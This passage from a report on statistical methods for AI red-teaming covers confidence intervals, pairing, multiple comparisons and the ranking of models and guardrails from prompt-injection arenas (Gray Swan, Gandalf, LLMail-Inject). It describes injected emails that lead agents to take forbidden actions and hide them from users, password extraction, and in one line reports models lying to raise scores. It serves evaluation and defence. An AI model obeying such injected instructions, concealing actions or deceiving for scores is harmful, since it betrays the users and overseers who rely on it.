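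In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present software from the UK AI Security Institute for hierarchical Bayesian models. They recommend these models especially when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points. The model of jailbreaks that Feng and colleagues use to extrapolate to many attempts is related, but it groups data only by scenario. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared a Bayesian hierarchical model with a cluster bootstrap on an agent benchmark. As the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning moved only a quarter as much as the bootstrap's.

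These models depend on assumptions that attack data may not satisfy. A bell curve may fit attackers poorly if most never succeed and a few are experts. The formula above also assumes that each scenario is equally hard to break on every system. If systems are weak in different scenarios, the model needs another term for each system-scenario pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests checking such a model against Miller's clustered standard errors, which make fewer assumptions. If the two disagree, the tester should find out why before publishing a ranking.

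### When no attack succeeds

If n independent attempts all fail to break a model, the true success rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. FAR.AI used this rule, called the rule of three, for the two models it couldn't break. For 1,000 failed attempts, the limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 breaks per million attempts.

Clustering weakens this result too. If ten people made 100 attempts each and r is 0.02, the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 0.9%. Testers can't estimate r from a test without breaks, so they need to get a value from elsewhere or count attackers instead of attempts. If none of ten attackers succeeded, up to 26% of similar attackers might be able to break the system. A bootstrap doesn't help, because every resample also contains zero breaks.

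Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change someone's mind. If a system's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 in favour of the lower rate. If the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The size of the test determines which claims it can support, and 520 prompts provide almost no evidence about harms that occur once in a thousand attempts.

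Finding a single break can be evidence for a lower harm rate. At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five breaks in 520 attempts, so finding only one is evidence for a rate of 0.5% over 1%. But when the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, one break is evidence for the higher rate.

Kaur also shows that a few attempts can be very informative if the attack separates weak systems from strong ones. If an attack beats 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, one failed attempt multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If the attack instead beats 85% of strong systems, one failed attempt multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Both attacks beat 90% of weak systems, so a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack useful for ranking.

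### Planning the number of attempts

Testers can calculate in advance how many attempts they need. Suppose one system has a true attack success rate of 0.5% and another 1.0%. With 1,000 attempts on each, we would expect about five breaks in the first system and ten in the second. A standard test at the 5% significance level would detect the difference only a quarter of the time, and in about 8% of such tests the weaker system would have fewer breaks.

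The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of a test, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For independent attempts on two systems with true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts needed on each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell 0.5% from 1.0%, testers need about 4,700 attempts per system. With the design effect of 2.6 they need about 12,000, or 156,000 for 13 systems.

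Detecting small gaps between strong systems takes a lot of data. Telling a 10% attack success rate from a 20% one takes only about 200 independent attempts per system, but telling 0.5% from 0.6% takes about 86,000. If a ranking separates systems by a tenth of a percentage point, its data probably don't support that distinction.

More attempts in the same scenarios help only up to a point. In a made-up example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable gap between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of answers would only reduce the gap to about 6.6 points. To detect smaller gaps, testers need new questions, or new scenarios in an attack test.

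### The gain from pairing

These calculations assume each system faces its own attackers and scenarios. If both systems face the same ones, much of the variation affects both, and a paired analysis cancels it out.

Suppose two guardrails each check the same 1,000 recorded attacks. The first blocks 820 and the second blocks 800. If we treat these as separate samples, the standard error of the two-point gap is 1.75 points, so the gap is only 1.1 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. But the testers know what happened to each attack:

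| | Second guardrail blocks | Second guardrail misses |
|---|---|---|
| First guardrail blocks | 780 | 40 |
| First guardrail misses | 20 | 160 |

The 940 attacks that both block or both miss don't help to decide which guardrail is better. Only the other 60 do. If the guardrails were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test compares the counts:

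(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7.

A value this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01). The 95% interval for the first guardrail's lead is about 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Without pairing, the testers would have needed about 5,200 attacks per guardrail to get the same precision.

The gain depends on how often the guardrails agree. If the first had blocked 110 attacks that the second missed, and the second had blocked 90 that the first missed, the totals could still be 820 and 800, but p would be about 0.16. Readers therefore can't do a paired test from published totals, so testers should release the result for each attack, or at least the four counts. The test also needs enough disagreements. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* excludes comparisons with fewer than 20.

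McNemar's test assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 40 attacks that only the first guardrail blocked were all variations on one idea, they would show little more than that it recognises that idea. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, accounts for this by resampling whole tasks when several attacks share one. When attackers adapt and no two systems receive the same attack, testers can still pair results by comparing the systems' success rates scenario by scenario or attacker by attacker.

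### False positives need the same care

A guardrail's false positive rate is also an estimate. If a guardrail blocks 10 of 1,000 benign requests, the Wilson interval for this 1% rate is 0.5% to 1.8%. At a company with a million requests a day, it might block anywhere from 5,000 to 18,000 of them by mistake. In Li and colleagues' comparison of four commercial guardrails, DKnownAI Guard blocked 16 of 166 harmless prompts. The interval for that rate is 6% to 15%, which includes the measured rates of all three competitors.

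Benign requests come in clusters too. A thousand emails from ten employees represent a company's traffic less well than one email from each of a thousand employees, because one person's emails share a subject and a style. Testers can usually collect large samples of recorded benign traffic easily. They need large samples because distinguishing a false positive rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 24,000 independent requests per guardrail. Pairing also helps here, if both guardrails check the same requests.

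Errors in the false positive rate also affect the detection rate. If testers use 1,000 benign requests to set each guardrail's threshold at a 1% false positive rate, one guardrail may actually have a rate of 0.6% and another 1.6%. The second would catch more attacks partly because it is stricter. A bootstrap can account for this if it resamples the benign requests and sets the threshold again each time.

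The F1 score needs a different interval because it isn't a simple average. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model to draw plausible values for the shares of caught attacks, missed attacks, false alarms and correctly allowed requests, then calculate F1 for each draw. In their simulations, the middle 95% of these scores contained the true F1 about 95% of the time, while ordinary bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

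### Thirteen systems and 78 comparisons

A ranking of 13 systems involves 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairwise comparisons. If all 13 were equally robust and testers treated every difference with p below 0.05 as significant, they would find about four false differences on average.

The top of the table is especially misleading, because readers would see a clear winner even if all the systems were equally robust. Suppose all 13 systems have a true attack success rate of 1%, and each faces 12,000 attempts with a design effect of 2.6. On average, the lowest measured rate would be about 0.76% and the highest about 1.24%.

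Holm's correction limits the chance of one or more false differences to 5%. Testers sort the 78 p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05/78, or 0.0006, the second with 0.05/77, and so on. At the first p-value that is too large, they stop and treat that comparison and all later ones as undecided. The p-value of 0.01 for the two guardrails would be convincing if testers had compared only those two, but it is too large even if it is the smallest of 78. The library *evalci* (2026) applies the correction to every pair, which prevents testers from counting only the comparisons they want to report. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a less strict method that limits the expected share of false results among the reported differences.

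Luettgau and colleagues say that hierarchical Bayesian models need no such correction because they estimate everything at once. Partial pooling moves extreme scores towards the average, so fewer false gaps appear. But this protection depends on the model being roughly right, and it doesn't guarantee a 5% limit on false differences. Bayesian models can also give the probability that one system is more robust than another, which many buyers will find easier to use than a p-value. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes *evalstats*, software that uses mostly non-Bayesian methods, but acknowledges that one of the paper's own recommendations is evidence for Bayesian ones. For a ranking, either approach is far better than reporting no uncertainty.

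Readers often try to compare systems by checking whether their intervals overlap, but this can miss real differences. If two independent rates each have a margin of 0.2 points and lie 0.3 points apart, their intervals overlap although the gap is significant. A ranking should therefore test the differences directly and turn the results into a range of possible ranks. With N systems, the range for each one goes from

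1 + (number of systems shown to be better) to N − (number of systems shown to be worse).

If two of the other 12 systems are significantly more robust than System X and seven are significantly less robust, System X ranks between third and sixth. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, distinguish rank ranges that are reliable for one system from those that are reliable for all systems at once. A buyer interested in one system chosen in advance needs only the 12 comparisons that involve that system, while anyone who publishes the whole table or picks the winner from it needs all 78 pairwise comparisons.

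Neuhof and Benjamini also show how much the ranges depend on what counts as a separate observation. They ranked 15 models on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. They could clearly distinguish the models when they treated each model's 570,000 answers as independent. To find out how the models would rank on new subjects, they treated each subject as one observation instead. The scores stayed the same, but the ranges overlapped and three models could have been fourth. A red-team ranking could change in the same way if testers switch from counting attempts to counting attackers or scenarios.

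With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. To avoid ranking systems on trivial gaps, testers can set a margin in advance, such as 0.2 percentage points, and call one system better only if the data show that its lead exceeds the margin. They can also look for the top systems without ranking all of them. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those that are certainly among the best K, those that certainly are not, and those that can't be placed from the data. A buyer who needs a shortlist of three can use such a result without knowing the order within the shortlist.

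## How red-team arenas rank models

Ranking strong models takes thousands of attempts, which red-team arenas can supply. The newest ranking comes from Hazard Hunt, a competition that Gray Swan ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models. Attackers broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts, the lowest rate, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%, the highest. Gray Swan has held 19 competitions since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and over $1 million in prizes.

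CAISI and *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) both point out that arenas have an advantage over fixed benchmarks because their attackers adapt. But the attackers also decide which models to attack, how hard to try and when to stop, so a model's attack success rate depends on those decisions as well as on its robustness. Gray Swan has published enough detail about two competitions to judge how much those decisions matter.

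### How an arena works

A participant picks a scenario and a model, which appears under an invented name. One scenario in Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena closely resembles the newsletter attack. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox. To win, the participant has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

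Participants can read the conversation so far, know exactly which action counts as a successful attack, and see the agent's response immediately. Most real attackers know much less. Participants can also make several attempts before they submit one, and the arena judges only what they submit.

Dziemian and colleagues used two judges. A program checks whether the agent took the forbidden action, and a language model scores the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always include whether the reply hides the attack from the user. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 use both judges, seven use only the program and two use only the language model. The team based the pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. In Gray Swan's earlier Agent Red Teaming challenge, participants could appeal against an automated verdict, and the UK AI Security Institute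 reviewed the appeals by hand.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena logs every attempt, including those that nobody submits. After the team removed duplicates, the log held 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 breaks. The overall success rate was 3.2% per attempt, or 12.8% per submission. The ranking uses the rate per attempt, so a successful attack that the participant doesn't submit counts as a failure.

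Prizes influence what participants try. Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 to 161 people in the Agent Red Teaming challenge, with prizes for the most breaks, for speed, for the first break of a particular model in a particular scenario and for spotting needless refusals. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had a smaller pool of $40,000. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the arena reopened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

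### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 44 scenarios, which the organisers released in four weekly waves. In some scenarios, participants chatted with the agent directly, and in others they hid instructions in data that it read. Each agent had rules to follow. For example, an agent acting as a medical clerk could look up only the current user's records.

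Attackers broke every model in every scenario, so the share of scenarios broken couldn't be used to rank the models. Gray Swan ranked them by breaks per attempt instead. The table lists the top four, the bottom three and o3, which was added late.

| Model | Breaks | Attempts | ASR per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,918 | 118,905 | 1.61% |
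| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,819 | 98,403 | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,380 | 57,382 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large | 4,084 | 65,599 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |

Even with over 100,000 attempts per model, models ranked next to each other can be hard to tell apart. The gap between the two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be statistically significant if all attempts were independent, but it isn't after applying the design effect of 2.6 from the previous section. Buyers also couldn't use the whole ranking, because seven of the 22 models stayed anonymous at their developers' request.

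The paper also reports success rates of 27.1% for indirect injections, 5.7% for direct attacks and 12.7% overall. These aren't comparable with the rates in the table. They must come from a different calculation, since no model's rate per attempt was above 6.49%. They do suggest that indirect attacks were much more effective than direct ones.

The organisers then built a benchmark from the results. They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in total. They ran these on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which hadn't been in the competition. A single attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, and with 100, it was close to 100% for nearly all of them.

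These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on some model. The rates after one attack per scenario distinguished the models reasonably well, but after ten attacks most rates were so close to 100% that they differed little.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next large competition for agents had 464 participants and 13 models. All the attacks were indirect, and in most scenarios an attack had to cause harm and hide it from the user. The paper, published in March 2026, ranks the models on 37 scenarios, excluding four pilot scenarios. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600 attempts). At least one attack succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios, compared with 13 for Opus. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude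 Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) were also low. The team asked vendors to switch off any guardrails on their interfaces, so the ranking compares models rather than the products customers buy.

The requirement to hide the attack affects the gaps between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the forbidden action in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of those also passed the language model's check. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% passed that check, which, combined with its official rate, implies that it took the forbidden action in about 2.1% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times that of Opus when only hidden attacks count, but about eight times when all forbidden actions count. The same calculation gives about 2.7% for Sonnet and 3.1% for Haiku, so the three Claude models are closer together on this measure than on their official rates. These figures are rough because nine scenarios used only one judge.

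The official rate is more useful to a company whose users see only the final summary, because those users probably won't notice a hidden attack. If an agent can do irreversible damage, for example by deleting files or sending money, the rate of forbidden actions matters more, because noticing the attack afterwards doesn't undo the damage.

The models also faced slightly different tests. Three of them couldn't read images and skipped the eight scenarios in which the agent operated a screen. Gemini did worst in those, with an attack success rate of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% when it used text-based tools. It would still have come last without them, but by a smaller margin. The team also switched reasoning off for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2. When they later tested Kimi K2 both ways on recorded attacks, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without, so leaving reasoning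 on probably didn't put Gemini at a disadvantage.

### How attackers' choices can change a ranking

Suppose that beginners find Model A frustrating and move to Model B, while experts enjoy the challenge and stay with A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' success rate | 4% | 5% |
| Beginners' success rate | 0.5% | 1% |
| Share of attempts made by experts | 80% | 20% |
| Recorded ASR | 3.3% | 1.8% |

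Model A is more robust than the other model against both groups of attackers, but the recorded success rate of attacks on it is almost twice as high. This could happen even if both models faced the same number of attackers and attempts.

The 50 most active participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena accounted for about 88% of the attempts and a similar share of submissions and breaks. One person produced a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Participants broke Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 noticeably more often when they discovered reusable attacks like these. Without that person, some models might have had lower break rates.

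A popular attack can also work better on some models than on others. In the Agent Red Teaming challenge, one reusable attack worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash but only 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, even though attacks overall succeeded most often on Llama out of the 22 models. If more participants had copied that attack, the ranking could have changed.

Models that join an arena late face attackers who have already practised on the others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have raised the attack success rate for o3, which joined late and ranked sixth. Clumsy early attempts lowered the other models' averages but not o3's, so o3 may have deserved a higher rank.

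Prizes can distort the rates too. The top five participants in that challenge each achieved 924 unique breaks, out of at most 22 × 44 = 968 combinations of model and scenario. They had little reason to break the same combination again. Suppose attackers stop after their first break in each of two scenarios. Attempts against Model A succeed 50% of the time in one scenario and 1% in the other, while attempts against Model B succeed 5% of the time in each. Breaking both scenarios takes an average of 2 + 100 = 102 attempts against A and 20 + 20 = 40 against B, so the recorded rates are about 2% for A and 5% for B. However, an attempt in a randomly chosen scenario would succeed 25.5% of the time against A and 5% against B.

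Under such prizes, breaks per attempt measures how much work it takes to break everything. This is useful, but it gives extra weight to the hardest scenarios. The published counts fit this explanation, since the five most robust models received about 104,000 attempts each, compared with about 68,000 for the five least robust ones that took part from the start. A tester with the full log can avoid this weighting by calculating a rate for each scenario and averaging the rates.

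### How far the organisers' safeguards go

Dziemian and colleagues accounted for some of these problems. Each participant saw different invented names for the models, and the interface listed the names alphabetically and selected the first by default. Participants therefore started with a more or less random model and couldn't single one out by reputation. But they could switch models at any time, and after a few attempts they knew which ones resisted their attacks.

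The team also found that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, with no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate, so the number of attackers doesn't explain why some models looked weak. But if 464 people took part and each of 13 models had about 145 attackers, the average participant attacked only about four models, and the counts don't show whether different models faced equally skilled attackers.

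The order of the models stayed largely the same throughout the competition. Each model's breaks rose roughly in proportion to the attempts against it, so the large gaps between models weren't due to a lucky week. The stable order is weaker evidence against self-selection, because it would have been just as stable if experts had concentrated on the same model from beginning to end.

Self-selection can hardly explain the gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's attackers would have needed to be 17 times as successful as Opus's for reasons unrelated to the models, and the same 50 people made most of the attempts. But a modest difference in attackers' skill or persistence could explain the gap between Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%), so the ranking is best read as a few broad tiers.

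Anthropic, a sponsor whose model ranked first, proposed the competition and made suggestions about its design and the paper. OpenAI and Meta were also involved, and the British and American government institutes have the full data, so people outside Anthropic could check the result. Gray Swan (2026) states that it pays for its public tracker's evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control.

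### The same attacks on every model

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. They took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two new ones. Models that couldn't read images received 2,449. This kind of test removes the participants' choice of target, because every model faces essentially the same attacks.

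| Attacks that had originally broken | Number of attacks | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | – | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that broke the most robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The team thinks the successful attacks on Opus exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, whereas simpler tricks are enough for the weaker models. Participants may also have developed some attacks on easier models before trying them on Opus, which the team acknowledges may have inflated the transfer rates.

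Only 44 attacks came from Opus, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the Agent Red Teaming challenge showed the same pattern a few months earlier, when attacks on o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most likely to work on other models. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses. Attacks that have broken strong models are therefore better for comparing strong models, because most other attacks will fail against all of them.

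The overall order was similar to the competition's. Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, at 2.5%, and the Claude family was ahead of Grok 4 and the GPT models. Open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models were generally weaker. This similarity is the best evidence that the broad tiers don't just reflect who attacked which model, although it isn't fully independent evidence, since the attacks came from the same participants.

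Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked last by a large margin in the competition but not in the replay, where 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% against Nova 1 Premier. One likely reason is that the replay included at most nine attacks per scenario for each model. Participants broke Gemini about 1,670 times, which was 19% of all breaks, but only 344 of those attacks entered the replay, where they made up 13% of the total. If participants kept reusing one trick that worked on Gemini, the competition counted every success, but the limit restricted how many entered the replay. Also, most of the replayed attacks were originally aimed at other models, while everyone who attacked Gemini in the competition could adapt to it.

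The competition is the better guide to how Gemini 2.5 Pro holds up against attacks designed for it, while the replay is more relevant to attacks written for another model and reused unchanged.

The mix of attacks in the replay also skews the results. It includes almost eight times as many attacks that originally broke Gemini as attacks that broke Opus, and attacks that broke weak models rarely work on strong ones, so the mix makes strong models look good. But each model also faced the attacks that had already broken it, which raised the rate for Opus considerably. Its 2.5% attack success rate over 2,679 attacks is only about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that had already broken Opus worked again, making up at least about a third of those successes. Without those 44 attacks, its rate would be at most 1.7%.

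The replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two new models, 16% of the time. None of them had been developed against it, which gave it an advantage over its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on that model again, the other attacks would still have succeeded against it about 37% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists these attacks better, though the replay doesn't measure how well it would resist attackers who adapt to it.

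### Later rankings and stronger attackers

Gray Swan's competitions and benchmarks have produced very different numbers for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results of a Gray Swan benchmark that uses strong attacks.

| Measure | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 0.5% |
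| Replayed attacks that succeeded | 2.5% |
| Scenarios that anyone broke in the arena | 35% |
| Strong-attack benchmark, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Strong-attack benchmark, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Strong-attack benchmark, 100 attempts | 63% |

The six results differ because they measure different things.

Benchmarks made from arena attacks also go out of date. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a success rate near zero, even with 100 attempts, on 19 scenarios from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark. A year earlier, attacks had broken nearly every model in nearly every scenario. Gray Swan and Anthropic also corrected grading errors in the benchmark, according to the companion page *Gray Swan*, so scores from before the correction may not be comparable with later ones.

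New competitions help keep the attacks up to date. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest against production agents, which comes closer to testing what customers use.

The leaders can change within months. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July results from Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark (the best model from any other developer), and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica reports that by December, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%) led, with Anthropic's models close behind. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie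 to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon may not be comparable, because Gray Swan's list of changes for December refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark and the July results may come from an earlier version. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last in both the December benchmark and Hazard Hunt, though the two had different winners.

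Developers also learn from the arena, because Gray Swan gives participating labs the attacks on their own models. Later benchmarks built from similar attacks can therefore be contaminated in the same way as guardrail tests.

Every arena ranking also depends on how skilled the attackers are. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI tested on a replica of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it hadn't trained on. Human red-teamers succeeded in 13%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*.

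Dziemian and colleagues called their success rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants knew more than real attackers usually do. GPT-Red's result shows that a more skilled attacker can do much better, so the rates aren't an upper bound. The comparison with humans covers only GPT-5.1, so it doesn't show whether the order of the 13 models would change. But if an attacker broke most scenarios on all 13, much of the gap between the models would disappear, as it did when the Agent Red Teaming benchmark went from one attack per scenario to ten.

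## Using arena data to compare defences

Gray Swan's two large agent competitions ranked models, but arena data can also help a company choose between guardrails if someone accounts for attackers picking their own targets. An organiser can do this by assigning attackers to defences at random. After a contest, a tester can still run the recorded attacks against every defence, or estimate each attacker's skill and correct for it.

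### Lakera's randomised experiment

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a randomised version of Gandalf, Lakera's password game, in which players had to extract a password at each level to reach the next. They collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions, where a session is everything one player tries at one level. The software randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a tool that summarises whatever the player submits, or a chatbot that may only talk about wizards.

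| Level | Defence |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A short instruction not to reveal the password |
| C1 | B plus a filter that searches messages and answers for certain words |
| C2 | B plus a second call to the same model, which checks the exchange for a leak |
| C3 | A long, detailed instruction |
| D | C1, C2 and C3 together |

Everyone played A and B first, then the three C levels in random order, then D. The random order stops any one C defence from getting most of the players who have already practised on the others.

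Pfister and colleagues scored the defences with a framework they call D-SEC (Dynamic Security-Utility Threat Model). It treats attackers and legitimate users as separate groups and counts whole sessions instead of single requests. The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers' sessions in which no attack succeeds. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. With these as the measures of security and usefulness, the weighted sum from the first section becomes

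V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR.

If every attacker made a single attempt, the AFR would be 100% minus the attack success rate. In longer sessions, it also depends on how persistent the attackers are. A tedious level can look secure because players who get bored and leave count as failed attackers.

The table shows results for the general chatbot running on GPT-4, with V calculated at λ = ½. The ordinary requests are 1,000 prompts from a public dataset. The borderline requests are 60 legitimate questions, on topics such as ciphers and password safety, that the team wrote to provoke false alarms.

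| Defence | AFR | Ordinary requests blocked | Borderline requests blocked | V, ordinary | V, borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, word filter | 43% | 3.4% | 26.3% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| C2, model as checker | 39% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| C3, long instruction | 93% | 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.96 | 0.95 |

C1 and C2 are practically tied on ordinary requests, but C2 is clearly better on borderline ones. Each legitimate session here had a single request. If users sent ten independent requests per session, only 71% of ordinary sessions would finish without a block under C1, compared with 95% under C2, so C2 would be better on ordinary requests as well.

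### Why the levels are only comparable to an earlier one

Random assignment gives each model and application a similar group of players at the start, but every level then removes the weaker players. With GPT-3.5, 21% of the general chatbot's attackers failed at level B and only 15% at C2, although C2 is level B with a checker added. Adding a checker can't make the password easier to get, so the likely explanation is that everyone who reached C2 had already beaten level B's instruction. Similarly, the AFR with GPT-4 was 93% at C3 and 78% at D, even though D contains the same long instruction plus two guardrails. Only players who had beaten all three C levels reached D.

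Pfister and colleagues therefore treat each C level as measuring how much security it adds to level B against players who can beat level B. This makes it hard to compare the same defence on two models. Level B stopped 38% of attackers on GPT-4o mini and 20% on GPT-4, so those who remained on GPT-4o mini were probably more skilled. A guardrail with the same AFR on both models would probably be more effective on GPT-4o mini.

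A weaker form of this problem affects comparisons between the C levels. Anyone who gets past C3 is unusually good, and these players go on to attack C1 and C2 but never C3 again. The cleanest comparison would use only the first C level that each player faced.

The 93% for C3 is also less reliable because, for the first three weeks, a bug put a wrong password next to the real one in the general chatbot's long instruction. Pfister and colleagues doubt it mattered much but didn't check. There is some reason to think it could have. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams defended a secret against each other, and all three winning defences used decoy secrets.

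Randomisation makes the attackers comparable across defences, but the defences can still differ in how strict they are. Pfister and colleagues put more work into the long instruction than into the checker, and say that their results don't show which type of defence is more secure. They warn that "ensuring equal restrictiveness across different approaches is difficult and can skew conclusions". In the table, C1 blocked about seven times as many ordinary requests as C2, so its slightly higher AFR doesn't mean it is the better detector.

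### A contest in which teams chose their targets

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, report what can be learned about guardrails without random assignment. In this contest, which Microsoft and several research institutes organised, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to plant an instruction in an email so that an assistant would send a message its user hadn't asked for. The first phase had 40 levels, one for each combination of four inbox set-ups, two models and five defences:

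- Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial text classifier;
- TaskTracker, a probe that compares the model's internal state before and after it reads the emails;
- a language model with instructions to look for injections (the paper calls it an LLM judge, but it works as a guardrail);
- spotlighting, which marks the emails as data and tells the model not to obey them;
- all four together.

Teams could attack any level in any order. They often developed an attack on one level and then reused it on others, so the success rate per attempt would have overstated the strength of the level where they developed it. Abdelnabi and colleagues instead used the team success rate, which is the share of teams attempting a level who eventually solved it. With GPT-4o mini and the inbox set-up that required stealing data, the team success rate was 60% against Prompt Shield, 53% against spotlighting, 44% against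 TaskTracker, 32% against the prompted language model and 17% against the combination.

Each team counts once per level, whether it makes ten attempts or 1,000. Teams still choose which levels to try, but the order of the defences stayed similar when the analysis covered only teams that had solved several levels. The exact percentages are less certain, because they could come from counts as small as 9 of 17 teams for spotlighting and 7 of 22 for the prompted language model. With 7 of 22, the 95% interval is 16% to 53%.

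Two defences with the same team success rate can differ in how many attempts it takes to break them. Averaged over the inboxes, teams that succeeded made 89 submissions before their first success against Prompt Shield, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the prompted language model. These averages leave out everyone who gave up. In Gandalf, the successful attackers on one version of level D needed only two attempts on average, fewer than on any of the C levels, even though 83% of attackers there failed.

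The organisers set each detector to block fewer than 5% of benign emails, so one could have blocked 1% and another 4.9%. The combination is the least comparable of the five defences, because it blocks an email if any of its three detectors flags it. If no two detectors wrongly flagged the same email, it could block almost 15% of benign emails. Some of its advantage may come from this extra strictness.

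### Replaying attacks through every defence

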